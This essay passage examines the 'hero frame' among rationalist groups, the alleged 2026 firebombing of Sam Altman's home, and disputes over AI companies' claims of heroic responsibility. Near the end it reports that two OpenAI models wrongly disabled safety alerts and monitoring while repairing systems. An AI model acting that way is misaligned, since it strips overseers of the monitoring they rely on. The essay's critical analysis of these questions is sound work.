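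Brennan found that the Zizians and the researchers at Leverage "felt like heroes", and like some of the most important people who had ever lived. They treated the small details of their lives as if the fate of humanity, or of all sentient life, depended on them. An interviewee who knew the Zizians called this a story in which they mattered and it was "justified for them to do weird stuff". Cegłowski had described grandiosity in almost the same words nine years earlier. The same interviewee thought that this habit of mind makes it hard to tell major events from minor ones, so that if an argument about the washing-up seems cosmically important, a gunfight with the police may seem no more so.

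But another of the Zizians' beliefs explains the violence more directly. They had argued for years for an unusual version of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, which says to always escalate when threatened. Roughly, the idea is that nobody will threaten a person who is certain to fight back, whatever the consequences. Brennan blames this rule for the attack on the group's landlord and for the gunfight. People with no interest in saving anyone might follow the same rule. Brennan also admits to speculating about the group's inner life, because it has no former members to ask.

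Mike Blume's case makes the hero frame look even less dangerous. He arrived at Benton House, the first rationalist group house, depressed, lonely and unemployed. In the mornings he told himself that the "lightcone", meaning the whole future of the observable universe, depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. He learned to program, became less depressed, and now works as a programmer who gives money to AI safety and global health charities. Brennan concludes that the difference lay in what his community did with his idealism. Residents of Benton House learned to drive, found jobs and played games that tested their judgement.

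Teams inside Leverage differed in a similar way. Those with a practical goal, such as launching a cryptocurrency, stayed fairly normal, while those that spent their days on one another's psychology went wrong. The teams shared an employer and much of its sense of mission, so the mission alone cannot explain which ones failed. It may still have made the failures worse, because people who think only their personal flaws keep them from preventing human extinction will put up with a great deal from anyone who offers to fix those flaws.

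Brennan chose these groups because they had gone wrong. To learn whether a hero frame raises the risk, one would also need to know how many people feel like heroes in groups that turn out well, and nobody has counted them beyond Benton House and a few comparisons like the one at Leverage. Many members were also poor, traumatized or mentally ill before they joined, and isolated afterwards. One interviewee doubted that rationalists are more dysfunctional than other people, saying that murder and abuse happen everywhere and that rationalists just have more interesting justifications for them.

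Little of the advice at the end of the article asks anyone to stop wanting to save the world, which fits this mixed picture. Brennan tells people to keep work, housing and therapy separate, to have friends who aren't rationalists, and to do things whose success somebody outside the group can judge. Brennan treats long, tense conversations about members' feelings as a warning sign, along with joining a demanding group with nowhere else to go. Brennan also advises people to check what everyone around them believes, by working through the argument or asking an outsider, and to trust a chain of reasoning less the longer and more abstract it is, above all if it concludes that harming others is permissible or that one cause is so important that nothing else matters.

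Brennan asks the wider community to stay in touch with members of failing groups without attacking them, to support struggling newcomers, and to be honest about how few people will ever get a job in AI safety. Brennan also suggests that rationalists "consider talking about" ethical injunctions, seventeen years after Yudkowsky published his, so Yudkowsky's rules had probably not become common practice.

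### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In an affidavit in *Criminal Complaint*, an FBI agent (Villalobos, 2026) alleges that at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026 Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Altman's property in San Francisco and set fire to the top of a gate. Nobody was hurt. About an hour and a half later, according to the affidavit, Moreno-Gama struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside.

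Police found he was carrying a document that listed the names and addresses of people who run or invest in AI companies. One part was about "our impending extinction". In another, he allegedly wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he "must lead by example".

Moreno-Gama faces federal charges over the firebomb as well as state charges, which the San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged with Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) lists in full. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, Newsday (2026) reported. His lawyer told the court that Moreno-Gama had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis, according to Courthouse News. By July the defence was saying that he had been in a state of acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), and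 a judge had set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. The allegations were still unproven at that point.

It is harder to tell whether he saw himself as a hero than whether he was afraid. The best evidence is *A Eulogy for Man*, an essay on morenogama, a Substack blog in his name. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) treats the essay as allegedly his. Most of the essay laments humanity, which it says AI is about to destroy because "a few insecure men at the top" decided so. It ends by asking readers to follow the spirit of two ideal figures: the Martyr, who will die for an idea, and the Warrior, who will also kill for one.

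Those are heroes of a kind, but they are not Cegłowski's clever technologists. The Substack essay *A Eulogy for Man* calls on humanity in general to fight the people building AI, and claims no special gifts for its writer. It even says that no Warrior can know that his act was good, and that he may have killed someone for nothing. Under Yudkowsky's injunctions, that doubt would be a reason to stop, but the essay presents it as another burden the Warrior must accept. If Moreno-Gama wrote the essay and did what prosecutors allege, a wish for noble sacrifice probably played some part, alongside fear and perhaps psychosis. There is little sign that he thought humanity's survival depended on him and a few others.

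Violence over AI does not require a belief in extinction either. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that earlier that month someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers". Two days after the firebomb, two other people allegedly shot at Altman's house from a car, though it is unclear whether he was their target.

Organisations that warn about AI risk immediately condemned the firebombing. Anthony Aguirre called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, also addressed its connection to Moreno-Gama, who had joined its public chat server about two years before. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned all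 violence and said that he had posted 34 messages, none of them an explicit call to violence, and had never held a role or attended an event. A moderator had warned him over one ambiguous message. PauseAI argued that peaceful movements make such attacks less likely, because without them desperate people would act alone with nobody to restrain them.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of the movement, disagreed. She told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that when prominent people keep insisting extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if a young, anxious follower turns to violence, even if those prominent people never call for it. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against lumping people who want regulation together with people who want to destroy machines. He thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign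 groups, and said that ignoring their concerns can lead to more violence.

Weiss-Blatt also pointed to an earlier scare that is harder to dismiss because it involved an organiser, Sam Kirchner, who co-founded Stop AI, a group that protests at AI companies' offices and blocks them. In November 2025 he allegedly assaulted a colleague during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up non-violence. Callers then told police that he was threatening to murder people at OpenAI, whose staff had to shelter in place. He was still missing in April 2026, when Goldman wrote. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025 and remains committed to non-violence.

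Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* connects the firebombing with the hero frame less directly. It argues that the AI safety field was built on the idea that "a small group of very smart people can save the world" without anyone's help or permission. Its members worked in private and gave frightened outsiders nothing useful to do, which left room for radicalized individuals. On this view, the insiders' hero frame did harm by shutting other people out, whether or not the attacker saw himself as a hero. The article also cites the climate movement, which has spread dire warnings for decades without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. That counts against Weiss-Blatt's explanation, although few climate campaigners have told their followers that everyone could be dead within a few years.

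## AI companies and the dispute over heroic responsibility, 2024 to 2026

Cegłowski aimed his charge mainly at people who feared AI, but some of them were already building it. Altman, his favourite example, had co-founded OpenAI ten months before the talk, partly out of worry about who would control advanced AI. In 2021 Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which presents itself as the more careful company. Altman and Amodei have both since criticised the idea of AI builders as heroes, in terms similar to Cegłowski's. Critics, including MIRI's president, think Anthropic still acts on that idea.

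### Prophets and the ring of power

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes how much good powerful AI could do if everything goes right. He began by explaining why he usually talked about the risks instead, and one reason was to "avoid grandiosity". He disliked hearing public figures on AI risk and heads of AI companies talk as if they had to bring about the new world single-handedly, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thought it "dangerous to view companies as unilaterally shaping the world" and dangerous to see practical technical goals in religious terms, two complaints Cegłowski had made eight years earlier.

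Amodei's plans were more grandiose than his tone. Later in the essay he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI, keep the necessary chips from its adversaries, and share the benefits with countries that support it. Governments have a better claim than a company to make such choices, but under this plan a few would still settle the future for everyone. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to use it. He described this as a test for the whole species and called it "inevitable".

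Altman made a more specific criticism in a blog post on 10 April 2026, hours after the firebomb hit his property. He wrote it partly to explain the "Shakespearean drama" between AI companies. In a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *'It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it'*, he compared "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", rather than AGI itself, to the ring in Tolkien's novels, which corrupts most people who touch it. He said this dynamic "makes people do crazy things". His remedy, quoted in The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction fears* (2026), was "for no one to have the ring". He wanted companies to share the technology widely and democratic systems to stay in control.

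According to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*, Altman was proud of refusing Musk unilateral control of OpenAI and ashamed of how he behaved in a conflict with its board. Sixteen days later, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) again raised the possibility that a small group would hold power in the future. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* was sceptical, noting that Altman excels at reassuring people that he is on their side. He risks little by making such statements, so what he tells his own staff is better evidence.

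In October 2026 Altman described three possible endgames for AI to OpenAI employees. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported the story, and Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese account of it, gives the details. Governments could set up an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the main laboratories could merge, or one company could get so far ahead that it stops everyone else. Altman called the last of these the "Eliezer" plan, after Yudkowsky, and The Information's headline describes the winning firm melting its rivals' GPUs. In 2022 Critch had thought that OpenAI did not share the idea of a forcible pivotal act. Four years later Altman discussed one with employees, but he rejected it and preferred the inspectorate.

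He also told them that OpenAI could not risk falling behind while everyone negotiated. A person can believe this without feeling like a hero if they think OpenAI's competitors would do worse.

### The case for getting there first

Anthropic makes the same case more openly. In its constitution for its Claude models, the company calls its position "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier and not leave it to others. Amodei had given the main premise in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he wrote that market forces make the basic development of AI seem inevitable, but that people's actions can greatly change the risks.

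Some invented numbers show what else the bet needs. Say that a careless company is certain to build powerful AI first, with a 30% chance of catastrophe. A careful company, for which the chance would be 10%, could enter the race and win half the time:

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%

Entering looks like a public service. But a new competitor may also leave everybody less time for safety work. If the risks rise to 20% for the careful company and 45% for the careless one, the result is worse than staying out:

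0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 45% = 32.5%

The bet depends on how much the new company speeds up the race and whether it is more careful than the others. The company has to judge both for itself, even though it has a fortune at stake. Several companies can each believe they are the most careful, but at most one of them is right. Yudkowsky's 2008 warning applies here, since people who would gain power from a noble exception are poor judges of whether they have found one.

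On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised a public attack on the bet. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject its attempt to "amass power in the name of the greater good". More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, and the share sale raised over $81 billion, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

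The Center's specific charges, as Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports them, are that Anthropic

- pitched recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that does the work of building better AI, to investors as a core advantage;
- dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development in February 2026; and
- lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". This is Cegłowski's charge about conduct, made by people who accept the danger he dismissed. The signatories included MIRI's president, Nate Soares; Émile Torres, who has spent years attacking the movement MIRI belongs to; and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. They could hardly agree on how likely AI is to kill everyone, so people can evidently find a self-appointed rescuer alarming whatever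 they think of that risk.

The signatories make two accusations that are hard to reconcile. Hendrycks describes a company that sincerely believes in its mission, but the statement also accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to attract investors. If the talk of safety is mostly marketing, the problem is ordinary ambition, and the idea that the company sees itself as a hero explains little. The Center's three charges fit either account. For example, a company might drop a promise to pause because it thinks the world needs it to lead, or because a pause would be expensive.

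Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced a limited pause. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This partly addresses the dangers of releasing models too early, but it doesn't answer the charge about self-improving AI, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. According to Huxiu, Anthropic had also promised in October to produce a policy on the speed of AI research by 15 January 2027. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes an acrimonious split that has already opened between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

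In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) objects to the race no matter who wins it, because AI companies are deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent. A company would have no answer to this objection even if it were right about its own virtue.

### Wei Dai's case against the ideal

The same worry about consent led Wei Dai, a computer engineer and rationalist who has long contributed to LessWrong, to turn against heroic responsibility, Yudkowsky's ideal of answering for the outcome itself. Another member had remarked that if many people take heroic responsibility for their own values, the few with destructive values may ruin things for everyone, because destroying is easier than helping. Wei Dai added that people with decent values and biased beliefs can do the same damage. In Wei Dai's view, several companies were forcing AI on humanity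 "without consent or political legitimacy", each thinking or saying that it was trying to save the world. Wei Dai thought that heroic responsibility, or a similar idea that did not come from Yudkowsky, was contributing to this.

Wei Dai also worried that heroic responsibility could weaken boards, courts and other checks on power, which exist because people cannot easily see their own biases. Someone who must get the job done no matter what has a reason to override a board that stands in the way, and a community that admires such people will find it harder to criticise them when they do. Wei Dai's example was Altman, whom OpenAI's board dismissed in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. If Altman believed the board was obstructing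 his mission, heroic responsibility would seem to have obliged him to fight it.

Some rationalists replied that this blames the wrong motive. One thought that Amodei and Altman wanted global power and influence, which is different from taking responsibility for the world, and that in Altman's case the desire for power came first. Wei Dai asked how anyone could tell the difference, and whether the difference matters, if power corrupts most people anyway. The answer was that responsible people turn down power and prestige for ethical reasons, and stay with a problem long after others give up. They also tend to accept narrow powers, such as an engineer's control over one system, rather than the broad power of a billionaire, who can do almost anything and so attracts manipulators. These are sensible signs, but they take years to observe, which is too long for a board that may have to decide in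 a week.

Another defender said that heroic responsibility already includes moral limits. Yudkowsky has written at length that high stakes do not release anyone from ethical rules, so a founder who joins a race he thinks is doomed, then squabbles for control of the company, has misunderstood him. On this view, Altman's fight with the board needs no special explanation, since any founder might resist being fired. But Wei Dai pointed out in the same discussion that Yudkowsky was the original advocate of building a friendly AI that would take over the world and make it safe. If Yudkowsky could apply his own ideal that way, others will too, despite the limits he attached to it.

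A third participant proposed a guard against the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for whoever most overrates an action to be the one who takes it. People could keep heroic responsibility but refrain from anything that some notable group considers very harmful, though the proposer admitted this might be too subtle in practice. Wei Dai replied that nobody had tried the combination, whereas boards and separated powers already exist and heroic responsibility weakens them. The proposer doubted that these checks make much difference to AI companies. OpenAI's board complicates both positions. It used its power and lost, which suggests that it was a weak check, but it might have been a stronger one if fewer people had put the mission, or their shares, above it.

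Nobody in the discussion showed that the ideal of heroic responsibility caused the race to build AI. Meta has joined the race without justifying its work mainly as a way to save the world, so money and rivalry were probably enough. The ideal may have had more influence on who took part. People who fear AI would normally refuse to build it, but believing that they must personally make it go well gives them a reason to take the job.

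### One per cent each

Effective altruists also argued over heroic responsibility as it applied to their own careers. A speaker at a retreat for organisers of university groups urged the movement to recover its ambition. The speaker said the people behind FTX had behaved recklessly and unethically but had an urgency that the movement now sorely lacked. The speaker recommended combining heroic responsibility with non-violence, hard moral limits and the lessons of FTX.

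A commenter answered that the ideal's track record looked bad even without FTX, and explained one reason with arithmetic. If 100 people each solve 1% of a problem, they finish it. If each of them tries to solve all of it and manages 0.01%, then together they achieve

100 × 0.01% = 1%

and 99% of the problem remains. The commenter expected that some would even make things worse. People who feel responsible for everything cut corners, neglect management and maintenance, and leave useful jobs that don't seem to solve the whole problem. They also talk themselves into long shots, taking a chance of 0.0001% for one of 1%, which is an error by a factor of 10,000.

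The figures are only illustrative, and they depend on somebody having already divided the problem into 100 pieces that fit together. If everyone in a movement looks after one piece, nobody may notice that a piece is missing. Still, Cegłowski wrote about heroes who seize power and overlooked the harm the commenter describes, which is that heroes waste their effort.

The speaker replied that people who take too little responsibility have done far more harm, by leaving poverty, factory farming and climate change to others. Such harm is harder to see because it comes from inaction. The speaker had never heard of anyone leaving a useful job because it would not solve everything. The speaker thought the dispute came down to how well the world will go by default and how easy it is to do good without causing harm. The two disagreed less than it first appeared. The commenter agreed that the wider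 world could use more of this spirit and was advising only effective altruists, and the speaker conceded that it "can be fraught" for the most committed of them.

Other participants argued about which heroes to imitate. One preferred people like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false, because they had not acted recklessly. Someone replied that Petrov made a rapid decision under great uncertainty, and that Oskar Schindler and Chiune Sugihara, who rescued Jews from the Nazis, were bolder still. All three are poor models for the head of an AI company. Petrov declined to start something terrible, and the rescuers mainly endangered themselves, whereas a company that builds a superintelligence endangers everyone.

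### Gray's forecast and Cegłowski's machines

Gray hoped that work on AI risk would "just feel like normal research" by January 2027. He was right that the field would acquire ordinary institutions. The signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* include professors at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley, as well as the heads of research centres, campaign groups and policy organisations devoted to AI, several of which were founded after he made his forecast. Much of the daily work has become routine too. According to Huxiu, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its models had wrongly disabled safety alerts and monitoring while helping to repair systems, and it promised to investigate further, much as an airline might after a fault.

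AI safety is still a small field. Effective altruists cite an estimate that between 300 and 1,000 people work on AI for every person working on its safety. Gray expected the hero complex to fade as more people joined, so it may have had little chance to fade yet. The work also doesn't feel normal to everyone doing it. On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over fears of human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how the announcement went viral and the heads of leading AI companies then called for a slowdown. Gray had pictured a lone researcher with an inflated sense of importance, and did not foresee that a company founded on the same fear of extinction would have the largest share sale in history.

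Cegłowski's technical forecast has held up less well. He treated superintelligence as a fantasy and doubted that machines could improve themselves, yet AI now helps with the research that produces better AI. Huxiu reports that Anthropic promised its policy on the speed of research because automated research could make capabilities grow faster than safety governance can follow. A leading AI company is now planning for self-improvement, the step in Bostrom's argument that Cegłowski thought had no mechanism behind it, though faster progress wouldn't prove that a superintelligence would turn on its makers.
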